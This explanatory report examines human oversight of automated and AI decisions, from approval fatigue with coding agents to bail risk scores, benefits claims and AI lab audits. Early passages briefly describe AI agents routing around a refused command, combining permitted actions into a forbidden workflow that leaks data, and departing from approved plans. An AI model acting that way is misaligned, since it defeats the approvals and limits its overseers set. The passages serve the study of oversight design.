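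Reports of damaged files show how approval fails outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 such reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

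Fatigue also makes past approvals an unreliable way for software to learn what a user will accept. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the person may have been tired. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, since an agent that is refused one command may try another way of doing the same thing.

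Some agents ask people to approve a whole plan rather than a single action, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. Users reject 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, which suggests that they take plans more seriously. They may reject a plan just because they want a different design, though, so the gap doesn't measure how many dangers they catch. The agent may also depart from the plan, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as an accurate account of what the agent would do.

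Setting limits in advance avoids these interruptions. The benefits office could let its agent read claim files and draft letters but give it no way to send a refusal. Anthropic considers this confinement safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new ability. Limits can also fail when an agent combines permitted actions. An agent allowed to read claimants' bank details and to email employers could send the details to an employer without breaking either rule. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem by showing reviewers the combined effect of an agent's actions.

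Ordinary users may find it hard to write good limits. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan asked 113 people to supervise a simulated day of an agent's work on everyday tasks such as spending money, sending messages and deleting things. The experiment compared approval of each action, automated review, and rules that the participants wrote themselves. According to Salerno and colleagues, the participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. This result counts against leaving each user to write the rules alone, but it doesn't show that limits written by a specialist and tested beforehand would fail in the same way.

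Monitoring lets the agent work while a person watches for trouble. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can do this well, because agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, note that monitoring can be continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events. They also ask how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. The number probably varies with the task.

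The most promising arrangement for the benefits office sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of an email, which is harmless as a draft but impossible to recall once sent. The agent could open files and draft letters within limits that specialists had tested, while an automated check stopped suspicious commands. It would need an officer's approval only for refusals, so officers would handle about 80 requests a day instead of 16,000. They would have time to look at each payslip, although nothing would guarantee that they did.

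The dispute over autonomous weapons is older and uses the same vocabulary of humans in and on the loop. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and a killing cannot be reversed on appeal. Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that nobody can approve each shot against a volley of incoming missiles. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can mean deciding in advance where and for how long a weapon may operate. It does not require a person to approve every use of force. It also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, so one of its main checks comes before adoption, as Green would want.

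## What the person should be able to do, and whether review catches errors

An officer who opens the holiday-pay claim before the refusal goes out can help the claimant only if the office lets them change something. Reviewers at the same point in the process may have very different powers, and those powers affect errors, consistency and speed differently.

### Five powers

The weakest power is to confirm a result. The officer can sign the refusal or send it back, but can't replace it with a different decision. If the software runs the same figures again, the woman gets the same refusal a few days later.

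An officer who can correct the inputs leaves the rule unchanged, so every claimant still faces the same formula and results stay consistent. A correction takes minutes. This works well for a mistyped figure. The holiday payment is harder to correct, because the form has a single box for the month's pay, and a lower figure would no longer match the employer's records.

An override can also work in one direction only, so that officers may grant a claim the software refuses but may not refuse one it grants. At the 5% error rate used earlier to price full review, the software wrongly refuses 3,000 people and wrongly pays 2,000. If officers could change any result, and wrongly changed 1% of the correct ones, they would deny payment to 780 people who were entitled to it. A one-way rule protects those 780 people but leaves the 2,000 mistaken payments in place. Australia's Senate wants aged care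 assessors to have this kind of override.

Deciding afresh means the officer works through the claim without seeing the software's answer. If officers working alone get 8% of claims wrong and the software gets 5% wrong, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 400 of 100,000 claims. They will disagree on about 12,200, which a third person will have to settle. In practice the errors are partly related, since an officer who sees only the one-box form the software used may make the same mistake about the holiday payment.

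The last power is to stop the system. An officer who notices the third holiday-pay refusal in a month could halt all refusals until someone fixes the rule, which would help people whose files the officer never opens. But a false alarm that halted the whole system would hold up 400 claims a day, most of them correctly decided.

| Power | Effect on errors | Effect on consistency | Effect on speed |
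|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the result | Delays errors without correcting them | None | Small, if officers only sign |
| Correct the inputs | Fixes wrong facts but not a wrong rule | Small, because the rule stays the same | Minutes per correction |
| Override in one direction | Fixes wrong refusals and leaves wrong grants | Lower, because officers differ | A full reading of each refusal |
| Decide afresh | Exposes errors that officer and software don't share | Reveals disagreements | Two decisions per claim, sometimes three |
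| Stop the system | Keeps a repeated error from spreading | None while it is off | Delays correct decisions too |

### What the law asks for

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right therefore depends on whether a person took part in the decision. The exceptions are the same as those in Britain's old ban, and people whose cases fall under one can usually still ask for human intervention.

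As in Britain, the word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a token sign-off, because the claimant may then lose the protections for automated decisions. Wilson and colleagues expect most uses of AI to fall outside the threshold for this reason. Regulators have replied that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of the gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender makes the final decision.

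Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies what share of errors overseers must catch.

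The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a watch list. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. If each person independently recognised 60% of false matches, only 16% would get past both. Two people who overrate the software will miss more. Green cites research on London police who judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

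Other policies, seven of the 41 in Green's survey, call for "meaningful" human review, a phrase that appears in a Washington State law on facial recognition. Green found no precise definition in any of the seven. Together they imply that reviewers must be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two further conditions, called tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to a person's reasons, and tracing means that the behaviour can be traced to someone who understood it and could influence it.

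A nominal reviewer can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose an officer has an override button but approves the day's 80 refusals in ten minutes without opening a payslip. A person took part, which is enough under a literal reading of Article 22. The software may comply with Article 14 because users can override and stop it, even if the office neglects its own duty to choose someone able to do so. The officer fails Colorado's definition, which requires a reviewer to consider the primary evidence.

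### Experiments on people who check software

Green reviewed the research in 2022 and found that people often discount accurate advice from software and rely on inaccurate advice. Explanations sometimes raised their trust in wrong answers. Training reduced automation bias but did not remove it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a larger synthesis with more mixed findings, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the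 AI's output.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments compared two tasks using the same screen, the same kind of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to distrust the AI.

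Those experiments mostly predate today's AI models, but the pattern has held with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to search for, read and analyse new experiments on a schedule. Its October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 results also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models tested are older than those now in use, and people audited only 30 papers at each stage.

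When the law requires a person to make the decision, the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and AI help usually improves the outcome. If software already makes a decision better than people do, giving an officer the last word is likely to reduce accuracy unless the officer knows something the software doesn't. Both analyses measure average performance across many kinds of task, but an office also needs to know how many of the software's errors its officers catch. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, which may be a poor guide to how people perform in their own jobs.

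### Judges who overruled risk scores

Courts provide evidence from real work. Many American judges see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, and they can ignore it. The scores studied are mostly simple statistical formulas, much older than current AI models.

NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) summarises a study of bail decisions in one American city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones. The researchers estimated that misconduct rates among released defendants would have been 2.4 percentage points lower on average if each judge had released the same share of defendants but used the algorithm to choose them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie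 and Yang, reports that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and that most of their overrides were no better than random.

The weaker judges reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, the weaker judges, but not the better ones, released fewer of the other defendants who came before them. Public pressure also did little to improve results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants changed little.

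*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges were shown a risk assessment in a randomly chosen set of cases. The judge's decision agreed with the assessment's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge could see it and in 69.9% when the judge couldn't. Seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate. Following the recommendation automatically would have been less accurate than the judge, because it would have imposed cash bail on too many people who would have caused no trouble.

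The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The first measured who picked the right defendants at a fixed release rate. The second evaluated the recommendations as given, including how harsh they were. A score can rank people well but be paired with a threshold that is too strict. A judge who overrides it to be more lenient may then be right about the threshold but wrong about which defendants to release.

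*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges in Virginia changed their sentences in response to risk scores but departed from the scores in systematic ways. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this literature and finds little sign that judges rely too heavily on scores, so automation bias is not inevitable. But judges still often use their discretion badly, even though they have standing, their own view of the case and no duty to agree with the score.

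### Recruiters, lenders and a biased AI

The European Commission's research centre tested whether professionals would resist an AI that they knew could discriminate. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third had no AI, another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

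The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The fair AI did not remove their bias based on nationality. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

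However, these people often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their own preferences influenced their choices, and most of them would have earned more money by always following either AI. An auditor who counted overrides would have seen active reviewers, but a high override rate shows only that people disagree with the software, and they may disagree in the wrong cases.

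Resisting the AI could cost participants money, because they earned more if their chosen applicants performed well. In the researchers' tests, the generic AI predicted performance with over 91% accuracy, against 84.5% for the fair one. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The experiment is therefore a reasonable guide to how bank staff would behave, but a weaker guide to staff who have a legal duty to be impartial.

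### Screeners who caught the errors

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from an accidental fault in a child welfare tool. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its hotline screeners a tool that scored each report of possible neglect or abuse from 1 to 20. The screeners decided which families to investigate, but they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the highest-risk cases. This made it harder to override a high score than a low one. The county later discovered that a glitch had fed the tool wrong data, often by recording zero where a family had a history, so some of the scores the screeners saw were wrong.

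De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and examined 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They had noticed a risk that the displayed score did not reflect. Families whose true scores put them in the highest-risk group were about as likely to be investigated whatever score the screen showed.

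The corrected score is only another prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that the screeners were right. The results of the investigations are better evidence, because social workers provided services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the other cases in that range.

The screeners did less well with scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly put a family in the highest-risk group, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all families the tool placed in that group. The need for a supervisor's approval may partly explain this. The screeners' overrides corrected individual cases and protected many children, but they apparently did not recognise the glitch itself, so the tool went on producing wrong scores.

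### Doctors with seconds per claim

The power to override an automated decision is of little use to reviewers who have no time to examine each case. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the American health insurer Cigna that compared tests and procedures with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. Where they didn't match, a company doctor could sign the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

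At that pace, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. The saving came from spending less time on each case, which a rule requiring a doctor's signature would not have prevented. Cigna replied that the system handled routine claims after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care, and that it helped to pay doctors faster. The distinction is fair, but a patient who has already had the test still has to pay for it.

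A target can have the same effect as a lack of time. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Managers told staff to keep actual stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%. If the algorithm predicted 20 days, a 1% margin allowed a case manager to depart from the prediction by less than five hours. The company said the tool only guided staff and that doctors made coverage decisions under the official criteria.

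Several states have responded by requiring a clinician to make the decision. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law passed in 2025 requires the medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation, which would rule out batch signing. Neither law sets a minimum time per case or limits targets, so a regulator would have to check the insurer's time records to detect rubber-stamping.

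Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls such review "procedural theater". He argues that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational for workers to defer to the software, whatever they think of it. In his own research, people who got direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more, and when it later gave bad advice, they missed even obvious errors.

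### Whether weak review is worse than none

Critics of human oversight also argue that a reviewer who catches few errors does active harm. Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that advertises a human in the loop to make a system look safe. Green argues that the promise of oversight gives officials and the public a false sense of security, so agencies adopt software they would otherwise reject. That promise also lets senior people shift the blame, as Detroit's police chief did. Green cites Austria's public employment service, which praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision but described it as a second opinion subject to human review when critics objected.

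Courts have also accepted human discretion as a safeguard. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can't improve sentences if it is never allowed to change them.

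Software can also shield the person from blame. In Kentucky, bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. The economist Albright found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that adding a recommendation changed decisions even where the predicted risk stayed the same. This is probably because a judge who follows a recommendation is less likely to be blamed if the defendant reoffends. The judge and the agency that bought the software can each blame the other.

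Weak review leaves people worse off if it leads an agency to accept more additional errors than reviewers catch. Suppose the benefits office would accept software with a 5% error rate if nobody checked it. If officers catch 20% of errors, claimants are worse off than with no review once the software's error rate exceeds 6.25%. If the promise of review persuades the office to accept 8%, then 6,400 people a year get a wrong decision instead of 5,000. No study on either side has measured how much review changes what agencies adopt. The claim that it does rests on court rulings, official statements and a plausible account of incentives.

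Defenders of review can also point to Robodebt. Removing the officer's inquiry from the scheme did not make anyone more careful about its legality, and recipients lost the one person who might have telephoned their employer. Even distracted reviewers catch some problems. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, which is poor but better than nothing if no automated check is available. Green wants overseers tested before adoption, but even he doesn't recommend leaving software unsupervised.

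The argument about blame is more persuasive than the argument for removing the reviewer. A legislature can keep the reviewer and still hold the deployer responsible for the result. It can also refuse to let the reviewer's signature justify taking away the claimant's other protections. Under those rules, a weak reviewer would add little, but the deployer would have less to gain from overstating the reviewer's value.

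### When review has worked

Successful reviewers have usually had information that the software lacked. The Allegheny screeners had heard the telephone call and could look up the family's records, including the history that the glitch had turned into zeros. The better bail judges considered drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, neither of which entered the score. Similarly, an officer at the benefits office needs to see the payslip, because the mistake can't be found from the assessed income and the legal limit alone.

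The screeners had also done the job without the tool until August 2016, and the study ended in December 2017, so their skills had little time to fade. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well. The tool gave the screeners a score without reasons, which may have helped by prompting them to go back to the records. Research on whether explanations help is divided. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear benefit in 2024, but in 2026 they found that people performed better with explanations. Spatola cites work suggesting that explanations reduce overreliance only when checking them is easier than doing the task.

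Reviewers also do better when they handle a defined part of the work than when they recheck all of it. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided the task between people and AI had better results, although other differences between the experiments may explain the gap. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline marks or the kinds of answer the AI marked badly.

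According to studies that Green cites, asking reviewers for a preliminary judgement before showing them the software's answer can help when they must review the whole decision. This is similar to deciding afresh but takes less work. Reviewers also need to know what counts as a good reason to override the software, and the recruiters and lenders in the Commission's experiment asked for this guidance.

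Faas and colleagues adopt a four-part test for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that the error has to be detectable. The Cigna doctors may have had the power and the medical knowledge, but 1.2 seconds per claim was too little time to use either.

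An office can test whether its reviewers meet these conditions. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for deciding whether a company's AI agent is ready for use, treats the reviewer's success rate as something to measure or state openly as an assumption. The benefits office could slip 100 closed claims with known errors into a training exercise, give officers their normal time per claim and count how many errors they correct. If they caught 60, their true success rate would probably lie between 50% and 69%. The office should also include claims without errors, because officers who changed every result would catch all 100 errors.

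## Which people should hold the power to intervene

The benefits office could give the power to intervene to at least seven kinds of people, and each lacks an advantage that another has. An officer who opens the holiday-pay claim can see the payslip, but she usually can't rewrite the rule that caused the system to misread it, and she may fear for her job if she tells her managers that hundreds of other refusals are wrong. A judge can make a binding ruling without that fear, but sees the claim only if the claimant takes it to court.

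### Seven candidates

| Who intervenes | Knowledge of the case | Knowledge of the system | Independence | Authority | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline staff | Good, if they see the evidence | Its everyday faults | Low | One decision at a time | Low per case, high in total |
| Licensed professionals | Good within their field | Usually little | Some, through the licence | One decision at a time | High hourly pay |
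| Internal review team | From the file | Good | Low | Can change rules if managers agree | Moderate |
| Auditors or an ombudsman | Samples and complaints | Depends on access | High for an ombudsman, lower for a hired auditor | Mostly recommendations | Moderate |
| Courts and tribunals | Detailed, but only for disputed cases | Little without experts | High | Binding | High, and slow |
| Elected bodies | Almost none | Little | Free of the office, but not of politics | Can change the law | Low per decision, but slow |
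| Affected people and their representatives | The best | Little, unless someone explains it | Free of the office, but with a stake in the result | None, unless the law grants it | Falls mostly on them |

Frontline staff are the cheapest choice for a single claim because they already handle it. A 12-minute check at €32 an hour costs €6.40. If a tribunal member on twice that wage spends three hours on the appeal, the same correction costs €192 and comes months later. A tribunal's advantage is that the office has to obey its ruling, although under Robodebt such rulings helped only the people who had appealed.

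Tribunals also need to understand the automated decisions they review. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on American public benefits, found that hearing officers often defer to the software. Some have no other way to reach a decision, because the software's criteria have replaced the older ones.

Licensed professionals answer to a licensing body as well as to an employer, which gives them a reason to refuse unsafe instructions. But the insurance doctors who signed denials in batches were also licensed, so a licence doesn't make up for a lack of time. An internal review team can compare a thousand refusals and notice that holiday pay keeps appearing in them, but it reports to managers who rely on the software to save money.

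An ombudsman can criticise those managers publicly, but usually can't make them act. Australia's aged care department, for example, only "noted" the Ombudsman's main recommendation. Elected bodies can make managers act, and they should decide whether holiday pay counts as income, but they can't check whether a particular payment was holiday pay.

The claimant already knows that. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give a similar example, in which software matches people's records across databases and the recipients are best placed to notice a record that isn't theirs. A claimant has an interest in the outcome, so someone else still has to check what she says, but that takes much less work than finding the error without her.

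### When an override defeats a policy

Sharing power among these people creates a conflict between those who set a system's goals and those who decide individual cases. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, call them the strategic and the practical decision-maker. In their example, a public employment service, politicians or senior officials choose software that serves a social goal, such as lower unemployment. The software predicts each jobseeker's chance of finding work and recommends help, such as a paid training course. A caseworker makes the final decision, and she may have useful information that the software lacks, or she may be prejudiced.

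A few overrides can undermine a policy even if each one is sensible. Suppose a job centre has 10,000 jobseekers and 500 training places, and the minister wants 200 of the places to go to single parents. Each of the centre's 50 caseworkers takes one place from a single parent and gives it to someone more likely to find work. Together they have changed only 100 of the 10,000 decisions, or 1%, but they have cut the number of places for single parents by a quarter, from 200 to 150, without anyone having decided to do so.

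Tschiatschek and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a standard set of data on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They trained a program to predict whether an area's prices were above the median, while penalising it if its predictions varied with two sensitive attributes, the area's racial make-up and its property tax rate. In simplified form, the program maximised:

Fit to the data − w₁ × (imbalance by race) − w₂ × (imbalance by tax rate)

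The weights w₁ and w₂ represent the policymaker's goals. Replacing weights of 0.5 and 0.25 with any of a wide range of others would have changed no more than 1% of the decisions. Someone allowed to override 1% of decisions could therefore make a system designed for one set of goals produce the results of another.

If different goals lead to the same decision 99% of the time, the choice of goals hardly matters for most people, but it does matter for the single parents if all the changed decisions go against them.

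In a second experiment, Tschiatschek and colleagues corrected a growing share of the program's recommendations to match the true answers, as an expert might. The fairness measures tended to get worse, because the true answers reflected existing inequalities. An expert whose overrides are each correct can therefore still defeat a policy meant to change the overall pattern. The experiments were simulations on housing data, with no real caseworkers, so they show that the problem can arise but not how often.

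One remedy is to limit how many decisions staff may change, but a limit also keeps them from correcting some of the software's mistakes. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases and staff may override only 1%, at least four-fifths of the errors will remain. Tschiatschek and colleagues want clear limits on what caseworkers may do, and want managers to examine the reasons when someone overrides the software frequently. They would also tell caseworkers what the policy is for and show them running totals for the whole service. Without those totals, a caseworker who sees only her own 200 jobseekers can't know whether single parents are losing places across the centre.

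Officers who depart from a policymaker's rule are sometimes upholding the law. An officer who grants the holiday-pay claim follows the statute rather than a badly written rule. Under Robodebt, staff who refused to raise debts by averaging would have obstructed the government's policy but obeyed the law. An office can distinguish corrections from objections to policy by making officers record why they disagree. An officer who records that the software misread the payslip should be able to correct the error alone. An objection that the rule is correct but too harsh should also go to someone who can change the rule.

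### The person who takes the blame

An organisation may also appoint a human overseer because it needs someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. She coined the title phrase for cases in which someone is held responsible for an outcome despite having had little control over the system. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, who takes the blame.

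Suppose the benefits office gives one officer an hour a day to approve 80 refusals, or 45 seconds each. She approves the refusal of the woman with the holiday pay, who falls behind on her rent and is evicted. A manager set the time limit and a programmer wrote the income rule, but the officer's name is on the file. If the office disciplines and replaces her, the next officer will still have 45 seconds for each case.

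Reviewers sometimes deserve blame. An officer lets the claimant down if she has 12 minutes, the payslip and the power to grant the claim, but signs without reading. If nobody could hold reviewers responsible, they would have less reason to be careful. But it is unfair to blame people for what they couldn't control, so an investigator should ask how much time, evidence and authority the officer had before asking what she missed.

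This affects the choice of overseer, because a junior officer is cheap to appoint and easy to blame. Australia's drafting practice treats the software's decision as that of a named minister or senior official, who probably never sees the claim but has the advantage of being able to change the rule and the 45 seconds.

### Three layers in a hiring system

An organisation can divide oversight among several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by 20 researchers, describes three layers. People in the real-time layer watch individual results and can change them before they cause harm. People in the systemic layer look for patterns across many results and can redesign or retrain the system. People in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts.

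In the framework's hiring example, software transcribes each applicant's answers from a recorded job interview and scores the applicant's fit from 0% to 100%, based on 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores.

Suppose an engineer from Brazil records her answers on a cheap microphone and scores 48%. The hiring manager works in the real-time layer, where a tool warns him about poor sound and transcription errors. He can ignore her score, watch the video and judge her himself. A technician in the systemic layer knows nothing about her, but sees on a dashboard that the scores of non-native speakers have fallen by 12 points. The technician can warn the others and stop the software. A compliance officer assesses whether the reported problem is a fairness issue, and can also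 stop the software and propose a solution.

Acting alone, the hiring manager would probably have rescued this applicant but missed the wider problem, while the technician would have found the problem but not known which applicants deserved an interview. The layers therefore depend on people passing information between them. If the manager corrects each bad score without reporting it, the compliance officer may never hear of the problem.

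When the researchers filled in their template for this example, they found a risk that the two official overseers would each rely on the other to act. The technician and the compliance officer can both stop the software, but the example lets them decide whether to do so. The employer could reduce the risk by requiring the technician to stop the software whenever the gap between groups exceeds a set size. The hiring manager also has a conflict, because his boss expects him to fill the job quickly.

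The researchers also applied the template to air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them find gaps in people's roles, but they did not measure whether organisations with three layers make fewer errors. In the hiring example, all the overseers work inside the process that rejects the engineer, so she still needs a court or regulator if they all decide the scores are acceptable.

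### What caseworkers and claimants need

*Rethinking the Loop*, by Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, gives people outside the office a larger role. It calls on agencies to involve three groups from the first plans for a system until its retirement: benefit recipients and their advocates, agency staff, and the developers. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, published the paper with the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub after a workshop with officials, experts, advocates and benefit recipients.

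Their requirements for caseworkers are practical:

- enough time to evaluate each decision, with more staff as the number of decisions grows
- clear authority, including whether they may replace a result entirely or only adjust it within a margin
- the raw information that the claimant supplied, as well as the software's interpretation of it
- the factors behind the result, the software's known faults, and its accuracy for different groups
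- training on automation bias and on cases where the software was wrong
- targets that don't reward speed over careful review

In the holiday-pay claim, the raw information is the payslip.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban don't want caseworkers to make up for a faulty system indefinitely. If software regularly gives people with cerebral palsy too little home care, senior staff should fix it. They should also investigate any sudden fall in overrides, because the software may have improved or caseworkers may have stopped checking its results.

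The report recommends giving recipients formal powers, either individually or through an oversight body. If they can't approve or reject a system, they should at least be able to obtain information from the agency and its contractors. The usual 30 days for public comment may be too short for people to understand software that took years to build. Agencies should pay participants for their time and not count the money when assessing their benefits, so that no one loses a benefit for advising on the software.

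A bolder proposal is that an agency should consider presuming that applicants qualify when it can't keep up with oversight and decisions are delayed as a result. This would give managers a strong reason to hire enough reviewers, because the agency, rather than the applicant, would bear the cost of delays. But the agency would also pay some people who don't qualify, and recovering the money later could cause the hardship that the presumption was meant to prevent.

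These recommendations come from advocates for benefit recipients, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that research doesn't yet show which kinds of oversight or training work best in benefits offices. They also warn that the cost of oversight will probably offset some of the savings agencies expect from AI, though they don't estimate how much.

Some laws also give workers' representatives a role. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, gig companies must involve them in evaluating automated decisions at least every two years. The directive also protects the staff who oversee those decisions from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, which addresses the frontline officer's lack of independence. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. California's SB 947 gives unions the less protective power to waive its safeguards in a collective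 agreement.

### Who should oversee AI developers

People are having the same argument about the companies that build the most advanced AI models, where a mistake could affect many organisations at once. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers: controls on its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor who assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

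The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of that month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

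An internal team knows the system best. Its members can examine a model during training and talk to the people who built it without risking a leak of trade secrets. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate these models already work for the companies that make them. But a team that wants to delay a profitable release has to persuade its own employer, as an officer at the benefits office would.

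Outside auditors are meant to be more independent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that developers currently do much of their own safety testing, so an auditor would at least add a second opinion. In September, the Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo said that third-party auditing had support from both large developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). However, the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. If three auditing firms shared the six companies equally, losing one client would halve a firm's income from this work, which could discourage it from writing a critical report.

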